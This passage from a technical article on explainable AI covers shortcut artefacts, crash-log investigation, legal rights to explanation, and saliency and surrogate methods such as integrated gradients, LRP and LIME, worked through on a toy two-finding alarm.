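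Both of these detectors were linear models with fixed weights, like logistic regression, so the researchers could read the artefact from the weights. They needed a post-hoc method for VulDeePecker, a neural network for finding security flaws in program code. They calculated an attribution over the words and symbols in each piece of code and counted which ones ranked highest most often. These included brackets, commas and numbers, and the numbers were often the sizes of memory buffers. In the training data, 115 of the 116 pieces of code with a buffer of size 32 were free of flaws, so a model could classify such code correctly in nearly every case from the buffer size alone.

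Arp and colleagues acknowledge that these attributions were hard for a person to interpret. They found firmer evidence by comparing VulDeePecker with a linear model that used only short sequences of symbols. At the same rate of false alarms, the linear model caught 96% of the flawed code, against 82% for VulDeePecker, with about one-eighteenth as many parameters. The deep network was therefore less accurate here, and comparing it with a simple model would have exposed the problem without any explanation method.

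Security analysts also face attackers who study the detector and change their behaviour, a problem hospitals mostly do not have. Arp and colleagues note that a model that relies on only a few features may be easier to evade. A detector that depends on a web address or a buffer size is inaccurate on new data and easy to fool on purpose, so an analyst who can see that dependence has found a weakness in the defence.

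### What a crash investigator needs

Many self-driving systems use separate modules to detect and label objects, predict where they will go, and plan the car's path. Engineers can inspect what each module passes to the next. An end-to-end network does the whole job in one step. In 2016, engineers at the chipmaker Nvidia trained one on about 72 hours of human driving. It turned the image from a front camera directly into a steering command, with no separate output for a lane line or a pedestrian. If the car drifted, an engineer could not look up whether the network had missed the edge of the road or had detected it and steered badly.

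The investigation of a crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how much those intermediate results can matter. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. The car's software had separate modules and kept detailed logs, which the US National Transportation Safety Board used to reconstruct the last few seconds before the crash.

The car's radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then relabelled her several times, as a vehicle, a bicycle or "other". Each time the label changed, it predicted her path without using her earlier positions, so it did not register that she was steadily crossing the road. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was likely. Because false alarms could make the car brake for no reason, Uber had programmed it to hold back emergency braking for one second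 in such a situation, and after that second it was too late to avoid her.

The board gave the probable cause of this crash as the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber's assessment of safety risks and supervision of operators. Opacity did not cause the crash, and the investigators could reach these conclusions because they had a timed record of what the car detected, how it labelled the object, what path it predicted and why it did not brake.

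If an end-to-end network had been driving, the log would have contained camera images and commands for steering and braking. If the company had kept the exact version of the network, an investigator could run it again and draw a saliency map for each image, which might show whether the pedestrian had influenced the output. The map could not show a changing label or a wrong prediction of her path, because the network would not have computed either as a separate result. It also would not show a one-second delay that programmers had added outside the network. Engineers need similar explanations when they review a near miss and decide what to fix.

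### DARPA's programme

The military faced some of the same problems and had money for research. In 2016, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced a programme on explainable AI, or XAI. DARPA wanted models that were easier to explain but still performed well, and explanations that would let people understand, appropriately trust and manage the systems they worked with. The programme focused on analysts who must decide whether to act on a machine's finding and on people who operate autonomous vehicles.

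Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, credit the programme with turning explainable AI into a formal research field. They also blame it for making post-hoc methods mainstream while interpretable-by-design models became an afterthought. They name LIME and Grad-CAM, two widely used explanation methods, as examples of what it funded. But the original papers on both date from 2016, before the programme's research teams started work in 2017, so the programme may have helped spread these methods but did not produce them.

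Afroogh and colleagues describe users' trust as the programme's central objective, but DARPA's own aim was for users to trust AI "appropriately". An explanation that made people trust a wrong answer would fail that aim, even though it increased trust. In a 2021 retrospective, the programme's managers reported that users preferred systems with explanations, but that explanations improved users' performance only when the task was difficult enough. They also reported that the effort of reading explanations could make performance worse. They concluded that no single kind of explanation suited every user and task.

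### What the law requires

Afroogh and colleagues write that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, "enshrined" a right to explanation in 2016. Lawyers argued for years about whether it did. The words "explanation of the decision" appear only in a recital, an introductory passage that is not binding on its own. The binding articles give people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Some scholars read this as a general description of the system. Others argued that information could hardly be meaningful unless it helped people understand and challenge the decision about them.

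In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice largely settled whether people are entitled to an explanation of automated decisions about them, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract that cost about €10 a month because a credit agency's automated check had rated her a poor risk. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that were actually applied to her data. It could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual, but a complicated formula would not be enough. If the credit agency claimed that the details were a trade secret, it had to show them to a court or regulator, which would decide how much she could see.

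The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, also requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the organisations that use them can interpret the output (Article 13). Article 86 gives people the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role that a high-risk system played in a decision with serious effects on them, but only for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. Most diagnostic software is high-risk because it is a medical device rather than because its use is listed, so a patient could not normally use Article 86 to ask about a misread X-ray. Cars mostly come under separate vehicle rules.

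The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Article 86, and for Article 13 in the listed uses. Article 13 was to start a year later for AI in medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying Article 13 until as late as December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for medical devices.

The United States has no general law of this kind, but for about fifty years it has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes the rules. The lender must send the applicant a notice of the "principal reasons", and the official interpretation requires these to "accurately describe the factors actually considered". In effect, the law requires the explanation to be faithful. In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces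 the rules, confirmed that they apply in full to complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025 and narrowed other parts of the credit discrimination rules in 2026, but lenders must still send accurate notices.

The rules don't specify what makes a reason a principal one. Shanklin and colleagues discuss a method from the bank Wells Fargo that compares the applicant with an approved customer and divides the difference in their scores among the applicant's features. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to the risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. The method splits the 4 equally, giving each of the first two features 2, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the missed payments and the recent applications. Yet correcting either the short history or the heavy credit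 use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either reason on the notice.

Shanklin and colleagues do not conclude that lenders should rank reasons by the effect of correcting each one alone. If either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one changes nothing, so this ranking would leave both off the notice. The two-finding alarm has a milder form of this difficulty, since removing the patient's fluid would leave the score unchanged. The law requires an accurate answer, but which answer is accurate depends on what the notice is for. An applicant who wants to find an error in the file may need different reasons from a regulator looking for discrimination.

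Under a 2016 US law, some programs that advise doctors do not count as medical devices if the doctor can independently review the basis for each recommendation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reissued its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. MYCIN's rule traces would have been a natural way to meet the condition. A program that analyses medical images cannot qualify, however good its explanations are, so the FDA regulates software like CheXNet as a device. In 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published principles that encourage makers of machine-learning devices to describe a model's performance, its limits and, where they can, its logic. These recommendations do not require makers to supply a heat map or to show that one they supply is faithful.

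## Saliency maps, from gradients to relevance propagation

Two heat-map methods can give quite different results for the same network and X-ray. Most of the basic methods date from 2013 to 2017, and researchers usually introduced each one to fix a fault in earlier ones. The two-finding alarm makes the differences easy to see, because a reader can work out most of the answers by hand. Its score is min(1, *a* + *b*), and the patient has cloudiness of *a* = 1 and fluid of *b* = 0.5.

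### Occlusion

The simplest way to find out whether part of an image matters is to cover it up. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across a photograph and ran the network again at each position. The fall in the score at each position *p* gives the map:

*M*(*p*) = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with a grey square at *p*)

Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether the network was locating the object or relying on its surroundings. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face with a square sharply reduced the probability of "Pomeranian" and made "tennis ball" the top prediction, so the network had clearly used the dog. In a photograph of a car, the feature map with the strongest response picked out some text on the car, but the prediction depended most on the wheel. A strong response inside a network therefore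 does not necessarily mean a strong influence on its output.

Occlusion works with any model and is a real experiment, like DeGrave and colleagues' swapping of markers between X-rays. It is slow because the network has to run once for every position of the square, and the map depends on the square's size and colour.

Occlusion can also miss evidence when the image contains more than enough of it. Removing the cloudiness from the alarm's input lowers the score from 1 to 0.5, while removing the fluid leaves it at 1. Occlusion therefore gives (0.5, 0), which accounts for only half of the score. If both findings were at full strength, removing either one would change nothing, and occlusion would give (0, 0) even though the patient had the strongest possible evidence.

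### The gradient

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, replaced the many runs with a single backward pass, the calculation that software already uses to train a network. They began with a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight shows how important the pixel is. A deep network is not linear, but close to a particular image *I*₀ one can approximate its score *S* with a linear function:

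*S*(*I*) ≈ *w* · *I* + *b*, where *w* = ∂*S*/∂*I* at *I*₀

The weights *w* are the gradient of the score. In a colour image, each pixel has three weights, and the map shows the largest, ignoring sign. Although the network had learned only from labels for whole photographs, these maps helped locate objects. In the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, the method had an error rate of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which was not limited to whole-photograph labels.

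However, sensitivity to a small change differs from contribution. For our patient, the alarm's hidden unit is saturated, so the gradient is (0, 0) even though the score is at its maximum.

Converting a network's score into a probability also causes saturation, because the conversion flattens out near 0 and 1. The gradient at a probability of 0.99 is about 25 times smaller than at 0.5. Simonyan and colleagues avoided this by taking the gradient before the conversion, but that does not remove the saturation in the alarm's hidden unit.

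### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, divided up the score itself instead of measuring its sensitivity. Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts at the output, whose relevance equals the score. It then passes this relevance back one layer at a time until it reaches the pixels. The total should stay the same at every layer, which the paper calls a conservation law:

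*f*(*x*) = … = Σⱼ *R*ⱼ (one layer) = Σᵢ *R*ᵢ (the layer before it) = … = Σ *R* (pixels)

In the basic rule, each unit *j* divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If input *i* has the value *x*ᵢ and the weight *w*ᵢⱼ, it contributes *z*ᵢⱼ = *x*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ to the unit's sum *z*ⱼ, and it receives

*R*ᵢ←ⱼ = (*z*ᵢⱼ / *z*ⱼ) × *R*ⱼ

If a unit with a relevance of 6 received 2 from one input and 1 from another, it would pass 4 back to the first and 2 to the second. Each input's relevance is the sum of what it gets back from all the units it feeds.

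This rule becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions almost cancel. If the two inputs contributed 1 and −0.9, the sum would be 0.1, and the same unit would pass back 60 and −54. Bach and colleagues offered two remedies. One adds a small number ε to the size of the sum, which limits the shares but loses some relevance. The other divides relevance separately among the positive and the negative contributions and lets the user set the weight of each group.

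Conservation does not determine which rule is right. Bach and colleagues show that, even for a linear model, a rule can satisfy conservation while assigning every input relevance of the same sign as the score, so that evidence against a finding appears as evidence for it.

The basic rule also fails to attribute the alarm to the findings. The output unit starts with a relevance of 1 but receives a constant of 1 and nothing from the hidden unit, so the constant takes all of the relevance and the findings get (0, 0). Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that on ReLU networks without constants, LRP with the ε rule is closely related to multiplying each input by its gradient. That helps explain why a saturated unit can cause problems for both methods.

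A different rule can give a different answer, but then the result depends on how someone built the network. For strengths between 0 and 1, the same alarm can have two hidden units:

*f*(*a*, *b*) = ReLU(*a* + *b*) − ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1)

For our patient, the first unit outputs 1.5 and the second 0.5, so the score is still 1. If we count only positive contributions, the first unit receives all of the relevance and divides it in the ratio of 1 to 0.5, which gives (2/3, 1/3). On the original network, this rule still gives (0, 0). The explanations therefore differ, even though the two networks give the same score for every possible patient.

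Sundararajan and colleagues consider this a serious defect. They argue that an attribution should depend only on the function a network computes, a requirement they call implementation invariance, and they give their own example of LRP violating it. The defect also affects DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, which compares each unit's output with its output for a baseline. For an engineer debugging a network, an explanation arguably ought to reflect the network's internal steps, just as MYCIN's traces reflected the order of its rules. But a doctor who wants to know which finding raised the score has less use for differences between networks that give every patient the same score.

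### Grad-CAM

Pixel-level maps also hardly changed from one class to another. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" could look almost the same as the map for "dog". Class activation mapping (CAM), the earlier method that produced CheXNet's heat map, avoids this problem by using separate weights for each class. But CAM works only if the network averages its last feature maps and feeds the averages directly to the output. Other networks have to be converted to this design and retrained, which in one comparison raised the error rate from 30.4% to 33.4%.

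Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, obtained the weights from gradients instead, so the network could stay as it was. For each feature map *f*ₖ, the method takes the gradient of the class score *S* in each of the map's *Z* cells and averages them:

*w*ₖ = (1/*Z*) Σ ∂*S*/∂*f*ₖ (over all cells)

*M* = ReLU(Σₖ *w*ₖ*f*ₖ)

On a network like CheXNet, Grad-CAM gives the same map as CAM, apart from its scale and any negative areas. The final ReLU removes the negative areas because Selvaraju and colleagues wanted to show only evidence for the chosen class. A doctor looking at a Grad-CAM map for pneumonia therefore cannot see whether a clear part of the lung lowered the score.

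Grad-CAM's maps looked very similar to occlusion maps but took far less computation. They were still coarse, only 14 by 14 cells for the networks in the paper. To add detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the map by a finer one from guided backpropagation, a modified gradient method that later did badly in randomisation tests. The finer map helped show the stripes on a cat, but the class-specific part of the explanation still came from the coarse grid.

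### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues wanted a method that would still work when a unit was saturated and that would not depend on how someone had built the network. Their solution, integrated gradients, takes the gradient at many points between the baseline *x*′ and the input *x*, rather than only at the input:

IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + *t*(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ d*t*

As *t* goes from 0 to 1, the input changes in a straight line from the baseline to the real case. For the alarm, the baseline is (0, 0), so the points on the line are (*t*, 0.5*t*) and the findings add up to 1.5*t*. Until this sum reaches 1, at *t* = 2/3, the gradient for each finding is 1. After that, the unit is saturated and the gradient is 0. The two integrals are therefore:

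IG for cloudiness = (1 − 0) × ∫ from 0 to 2/3 of 1 d*t* = 2/3

IG for fluid = (0.5 − 0) × ∫ from 0 to 2/3 of 1 d*t* = 1/3

The attributions add up to 1, the amount by which the patient's score exceeds the baseline score. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. It guarantees sensitivity, which means that if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and have different scores, that feature must receive some credit. The plain gradient can violate sensitivity, as it would for a patient with no fluid and *a* slightly above 1.

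Software replaces the integral with a sum over a limited number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise developers to check the total and use more points if it is too far off. This check helps catch numerical errors, but it cannot show that the baseline was a sensible choice.

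The straight line is also a choice. If we introduced all the cloudiness first and then the fluid, the attribution would be (1, 0). The opposite order would give (0.5, 0.5). Both attributions are complete, and neither depends on how the network is built. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because it is the only single path that always gives equal credit to two inputs that play the same role and have the same values. They acknowledge that averaging over all orders, as Shapley values do, also treats such inputs equally and can give a different answer. The axioms therefore rule out many methods but leave more than one.

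### The choice of baseline

Integrated gradients explains the difference between the input's score and a baseline's score, so its attributions depend on the baseline. Suppose we compared our patient with an average one who had *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.3. The baseline score would be 0.5, and the attribution would be (0.4, 0.1). Cloudiness would get four times as much credit as fluid, rather than twice, although neither the alarm nor the patient had changed.

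*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) splits the formula into two factors, the distance from the baseline and the accumulated gradients. Because the method multiplies them, a pixel that matches its baseline value always gets zero, however much the network relied on it. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) describe the same effect in methods that multiply a gradient by the pixel's value. For example, if black is 0, the map for a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball.

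Black can be a sign of disease on an X-ray. In a pneumothorax, for example, dark air fills the space where part of the lung should be. Suppose a pixel in this space has a brightness of 0.05 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The software multiplies the accumulated gradient by 0.05 if the baseline is black and by −0.95 if it is white. The gradients also differ, because the path runs through different images, but the small multiplier makes it hard for this pixel to receive much credit with a black baseline. A white baseline makes it hard for bright areas, such as dense fluid, to receive credit. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) gives a similar example from photographs of skin, where a black baseline can assign no importance to a dark melanoma.

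Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and contains no signal. The score is easy to check, but whether an image contains a signal depends on the disease. In *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025), Geiger, Wagner and colleagues propose that a medical baseline should also look like a plausible healthy version of the same patient's image. They trained generative models to produce these images and compared the images with simpler baselines on three kinds of medical image.

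One of their measures was the share of the attribution that fell outside the area annotators had marked as diseased. On chest X-rays, it was 92% with a black baseline, 90% with white, 94% with random noise and 87% with a blurred copy of the image. The best generated baseline reduced it to 85%. On brain scans, black did much better than white, with 65% against 84%, and the best generated baseline reached 60%. This suggests that no single shade suits every kind of scan.

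A map that matches the annotators' marks is more plausible, but not necessarily more faithful. Suppose a model detects a pneumothorax from the chest drain, and the generated baseline removes the collapse but leaves the drain. The drain then has the same pixels in both images, so the map assigns it no relevance even though the model relied on it. A careful user could still notice the problem, because the model would give the supposedly healthy baseline a high score. Geiger and colleagues require a low baseline score partly because a high one means that the baseline does not represent the absence of disease for the model.

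Some researchers now treat the baseline as a setting to tune. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) uses 36 points for integrated gradients, tries an all-zero image and one with the average pixel value as baselines, and keeps the one whose maps best match the marked regions in its training data. This is reasonable for finding lesions, but when the aim is to discover what the model used, it favours a baseline that puts the evidence where a radiologist would expect it. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method rests on assumptions, and ask researchers to report the baseline and the path along with the map.

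### SmoothGrad

Gradient maps of photographs often look like scattered dots. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that much of this was noise caused by meaningless fluctuations in the gradient. They tracked one pixel's gradient while changing a photograph too slightly for a person to notice. The gradient rose and fell sharply, even though the network's prediction stayed correct throughout.

Their method, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image, calculates a gradient map, repeats this *n* times and takes the average:

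*M̂*(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σ *M*(*x* + noise)

"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" reports that noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the image's brightness range usually gave the clearest maps, and that averaging the maps of more than 50 noisy copies made little visible difference. The researchers judged the results by eye, including on a random sample of 200 images, because they had no correct map to compare them with. They also acknowledged that some of the scattered pixels might really matter to the network. A smoother map is easier to read, but that doesn't show that the scattered pixels were irrelevant.

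If SmoothGrad keeps the plus and minus signs when it averages gradients, the result is the exact gradient of a slightly different model, one that averages its score over noisy copies of the image. Many saliency maps drop the signs before averaging, and Sarpong and Commey point out that the result is then no longer the gradient of any such smoothed model.

SmoothGrad, which was not meant to solve saturation, does little for the alarm. With 20% noise, about 4% of the noisy copies have findings that add up to less than 1, so the average gradient is roughly (0.04, 0.04). Both findings get the same small number because the gradient does not reflect how strong each one is. Half of the copies also have a cloudiness above 1, which no patient can have. *AdaptGrad* (2024) identifies such impossible values as a source of further noise in image maps and adjusts the sampling to reduce that noise.

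### A location without a reason

Even a complete attribution leaves out how the network combined the evidence. Suppose that a second alarm simply multiplies the sum of the findings by two thirds:

*g*(*a*, *b*) = (2/3)(*a* + *b*)

For our patient, the second alarm's score is 1 and integrated gradients again gives (2/3, 1/3). Yet if treatment removed all the fluid, the first alarm's score would stay at 1, while the second's would fall to 2/3. A doctor who saw only the score and the attribution could not tell which alarm was in use, but a rule trace that included the formula would show this.

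With an image, the reader also has to guess which feature of a highlighted area mattered, as with the collapsed lung and the chest drain.

Sundararajan and colleagues' example from eye disease shows how easily such a guess can go wrong. In a photograph of a retina, integrated gradients were positive around the edges of lesions and negative inside them, so the researchers concluded that the network relied mainly on the boundaries. But they had used a black baseline, so a negative value means that the score fell, on balance, as those pixels brightened from black. If the lesions were dark, a network that responded to dark spots could have produced the same pattern. Changing the brightness inside the lesions while leaving their edges alone would help distinguish the two explanations. The researchers acknowledge that they do not address interactions between features or "the logic employed by the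 network".

### Attention weights

Most of these methods were developed for networks that process images with small, sliding filters. Many newer image models, and nearly all large language models, are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, such as patches of an image or pieces of words. In a self-attention layer, each token then collects information from the others:

*A* = softmax(*QK*ᵀ/√*d*), output = *AV*

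The network calculates *Q*, *K* and *V* from the tokens. *Q* and *K* determine how well each pair of tokens matches, and *d* is the length of their vectors. Softmax turns the matches into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1 for each token. *V* contains the information that each token passes on. A layer usually has several sets of attention weights, called heads.

Attention weights are easy to draw as a heat map because the network has already calculated them. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) includes this as its simplest comparison method, averaging the weights over all layers and heads. But a patch's contribution is its weight multiplied by the value it passes on, so the weights show only part of it. A patch with a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.1 contributes 0.09, while a patch with a weight of only 0.1 and a value of 5 contributes 0.5,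 over five times as much.

Attention weights have other limitations as a measure of attribution. They are never negative, so they cannot show evidence against a class, and they are the same whichever class one wants to explain. In later layers, each token contains information from many others, so a high weight on one patch need not mean the evidence came from that part of the image. Some information also bypasses attention through skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. As *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) notes, a token can therefore receive high attention without being important for the final class.

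Researchers had argued about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions before transformers became common in medical imaging. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested language models and found that attention weights often did not correlate with gradient-based measures of importance, and that very different weights could lead to equivalent predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the answer depends on how one defines explanation, and that a fair test must consider the whole model. Such alternative weights performed poorly when they tested them in a simple diagnostic model, which suggests that the original weights had captured something useful.

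The reply shows that attention can be informative, but not that it measures each token's contribution. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that saliency methods already exist for finding which inputs mattered most. Attention remains useful for studying how information moves through the network.

### Relevance propagation in transformers

Attention rollout, an early attempt to improve on raw attention, multiplies the attention weights from successive layers. This partly accounts for how tokens mix, but not for the nonlinear steps between attention layers. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) describes the resulting maps as noisy and the same for every class. In one example, rollout highlights both dogs in a photograph when the prediction concerns only one.

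LRP offered a way to include the missing steps. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used it to measure which heads mattered in a translation model, but did not trace relevance back to the input words. In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020), Chefer, Gur and Wolf went further and produced maps for particular classes. Their method passes relevance back through the network and uses it, together with gradients, to weight each layer's attention. It then combines the weighted attention from all the layers, accounting for skip connections. In images with several objects, the maps could separate the evidence for one class from that for another.

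Attention makes conservation difficult because the layer multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. In an ordinary layer, the weights are fixed after training, so LRP can divide a unit's relevance among its inputs. In *AV*, the values *V* come from the tokens, but so do the weights *A*. Layer normalisation, which rescales each token using its own mean and variance, causes a similar problem. *Playing the network backward* (2026) describes two main solutions:

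- Conservative propagation, from 2022, treats *A* and the normalisation statistics as constants and sends relevance back only through *V*.
- AttnLRP, from 2024, also sends relevance back through the softmax and the product of *Q* and *K*.

The first solution is simpler, but it leaves out why the network attended to one patch rather than another. Suppose a label in the corner of an X-ray makes a model attend to the left lung. If the label passes on little information of its own, conservative propagation may give nearly all the relevance to the lung, whereas AttnLRP can give some of it to the label. However, AttnLRP's rules are more complicated, and each requires a further decision about how to divide the relevance.

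Software details also matter. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports that early versions of LRP for transformers applied its rules only within attention blocks and omitted the blocks that process each token separately. Newer software covers more of the network with less manual work. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses a version that needs only one backward pass and multiplies each input by a modified gradient. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) runs LRP automatically over the record of operations that standard machine-learning software keeps. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) applies AttnLRP to models that process images and text together, and calculates a relevance score for each token.

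These methods can give different answers for transformers. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) examines cases where LRP disagrees with removing one token at a time, which is occlusion applied to text. Disagreement alone does not show that LRP is wrong. If a radiology report mentions the same finding twice, removing either mention may leave the prediction unchanged, so leave-one-out would give no credit to either.

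## Surrogate models, from rule extraction to LIME and SHAP

In the early 1990s, several researchers tried to express what a neural network had learned as rules that a person could read, much like MYCIN's. This work, known as rule extraction, produced surrogate models, which are simple models that imitate a complex one. Unlike a heat map, a surrogate makes its own predictions, so one can count how often it agrees with the network.

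The early programs often produced too many rules. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* describes programs that treated each hidden unit as a switch and wrote rules of the form "if A and B and C". Such rules suit a unit badly because a unit adds up evidence. Describing a unit that switches on whenever at least three of ten findings are present takes 120 of these rules. In Craven and Shavlik's earlier experiments, the rule sets were typically far too complex to understand.

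### Growing a tree from a network's answers

Craven and Shavlik's program, TREPAN, sends inputs to the network, records the outputs and grows a decision tree to reproduce them. It does not use the network's weights.

TREPAN first replaces the training examples' labels with the network's answers. It then chooses the yes-or-no question that best separates the classes and divides the examples into two branches. An ordinary tree-learning program has fewer examples left at each level, so it often chooses its lower questions badly. TREPAN can add examples by generating random inputs that meet all the conditions leading to a branch and having the network label them. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, TREPAN considered at least 1,000 examples before choosing each question. A question could also take the form "are at least three of these ten findings present?", which replaces the 120 rules.

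To decide where the next question should go, TREPAN gives each branch a priority:

priority = reach × (1 − fidelity)

Reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the branch. Fidelity is the share of those inputs for which the tree and the network give the same answer. The tree grows first at the branch where the two disagree on the most inputs.

Fidelity is also the usual measure of a finished surrogate. It differs from accuracy, which compares the tree's answers with the correct ones. On records of 303 heart patients, TREPAN's trees had a fidelity of 94.1%. Their accuracy was 81.8%, compared with 84.5% for the networks and 71.0% for C4.5, a standard program that learned trees directly from the data. In a task about protein-coding DNA, TREPAN needed an average of 10 questions, compared with 155 for C4.5, and TREPAN's trees were slightly more accurate. Fidelity was lowest, at 85.7%, for promoters,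 the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins.

TREPAN needs only a model's answers, so it works on almost any model. In *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, Craven (1996) applied it to ensembles of networks, to a network that forecast exchange rates and to one that controlled lifts.

High fidelity has two limits. At 94.1% fidelity, the tree and the network disagreed about roughly 18 of the 303 heart patients, and a doctor cannot tell whether a given patient is among them. Fidelity also compares only the models' answers, not the evidence behind them. If nearly every collapsed lung in the test images has a drain beside it, a tree that uses the lung's appearance can agree with a network that relies on the drain. Shanklin and colleagues note that some researchers use "fidelity" as a synonym for faithfulness, which hides this difference.

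### Why one small tree is not enough

A small tree can only approximate the two-finding alarm. Suppose the alarm sounds when its score reaches 1, which happens when *a* + *b* is at least 1, and every combination of strengths is equally common. A tree with one question, whether cloudiness is at least 0.5, matches the alarm for 75% of patients. On a graph of the two strengths, the alarm's boundary is a diagonal line. Each question in the tree is about one finding and splits the graph along a horizontal or vertical line, so the tree's boundary can only follow the diagonal in steps. Three well-chosen questions raise the fidelity to 87.5%, and 15 raise it to about 97%.

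Halving the remaining disagreement takes about twice as many questions. With three findings, the boundary is a surface rather than a line, so the same improvement takes about four times as many, and the multiple grows with each further input. Questions such as "at least three of ten" help, but Craven and Shavlik acknowledge that some networks may need very large trees. They capped their trees at 15 questions to keep them readable, and their networks, which had a single hidden layer of at most 40 units, were far smaller than CheXNet.

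Later researchers mostly stopped trying to imitate the whole network and instead built surrogates that have to match it only near one input. Ras and colleagues call the first approach model translation and the second local approximation.

### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), the best-known local surrogate. Its premise is that even a complicated decision boundary may be nearly straight within a small region, so a linear model can be accurate there although it would fail elsewhere.

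For an X-ray, the software first divides the image into superpixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It then makes many copies of the image, greys out a random selection of patches in each, and runs the network on every copy. Finally, it fits a linear model that predicts the network's score from a list of ones and zeros marking which patches are present. A patch with a large positive coefficient supported the prediction. For text, words take the place of patches.

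Formally, LIME chooses the simple model *g* that minimises

*L*(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*), where *L* = Σ π(*z*) (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))²

Here *f* is the network, *z* is an altered copy and *z*′ is its list of ones and zeros. The term Ω penalises complexity, in practice by limiting the explanation to *K* patches or words, with *K* set to what a reader can take in. The weight π(*z*) = exp(−*D*²/σ²) falls as the distance *D* between the copy and the original grows, so the fit depends mostly on copies that resemble the original. The user sets σ, which determines how quickly the weight falls.

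One of the paper's examples is a program that classified online messages as being about Christianity or atheism, with 94% accuracy on the test messages. LIME's explanation of one prediction listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words with no connection to either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The program's accuracy fell to 57.3% on web pages about the same two subjects.

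Ribeiro and colleagues also deliberately trained a classifier to rely on a shortcut, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before the students saw LIME's explanations, 12 of them mentioned snow as a possible cue, and 10 trusted the classifier. Afterwards, 25 mentioned snow and 3 trusted the classifier.

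A model's reliance on snow is easy to show with LIME, because snow fills patches that LIME can grey out. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the presence or absence of patches could not explain a model that labels sepia photographs "retro", since the tint is everywhere. The widespread traces that identified the hospital in Zech and colleagues' X-rays would be similarly hard to show with patches.

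The linear model may also fit badly even close to the input. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring its error on the altered copies and showing the result to the user. With the two-finding alarm, one can do this by hand. Our patient has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, and each finding is either present at that strength or absent. The alarm's score is 1 with both findings, 1 with cloudiness alone, 0.5 with fluid alone and 0 with neither. If all four combinations have equal weight, the best linear fit is

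*g* = 0.125 + 0.75 × (cloudiness present) + 0.25 × (fluid present)

For our patient, this fit predicts 1.125, although the alarm can never exceed 1. The fit is also off by 0.125 on each of the other three scores, because a sum of separate effects cannot reproduce a score that stops rising.

The coefficients depend on the distance weights. If each removed finding halves a copy's weight, the coefficients become 0.67 and 0.17. If the weights fall much more steeply, the coefficients approach 0.5 and 0, the same as occlusion. Nothing about the alarm or the patient determines how wide the neighbourhood should be, so two careful analysts could report different coefficients.

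### Anchors

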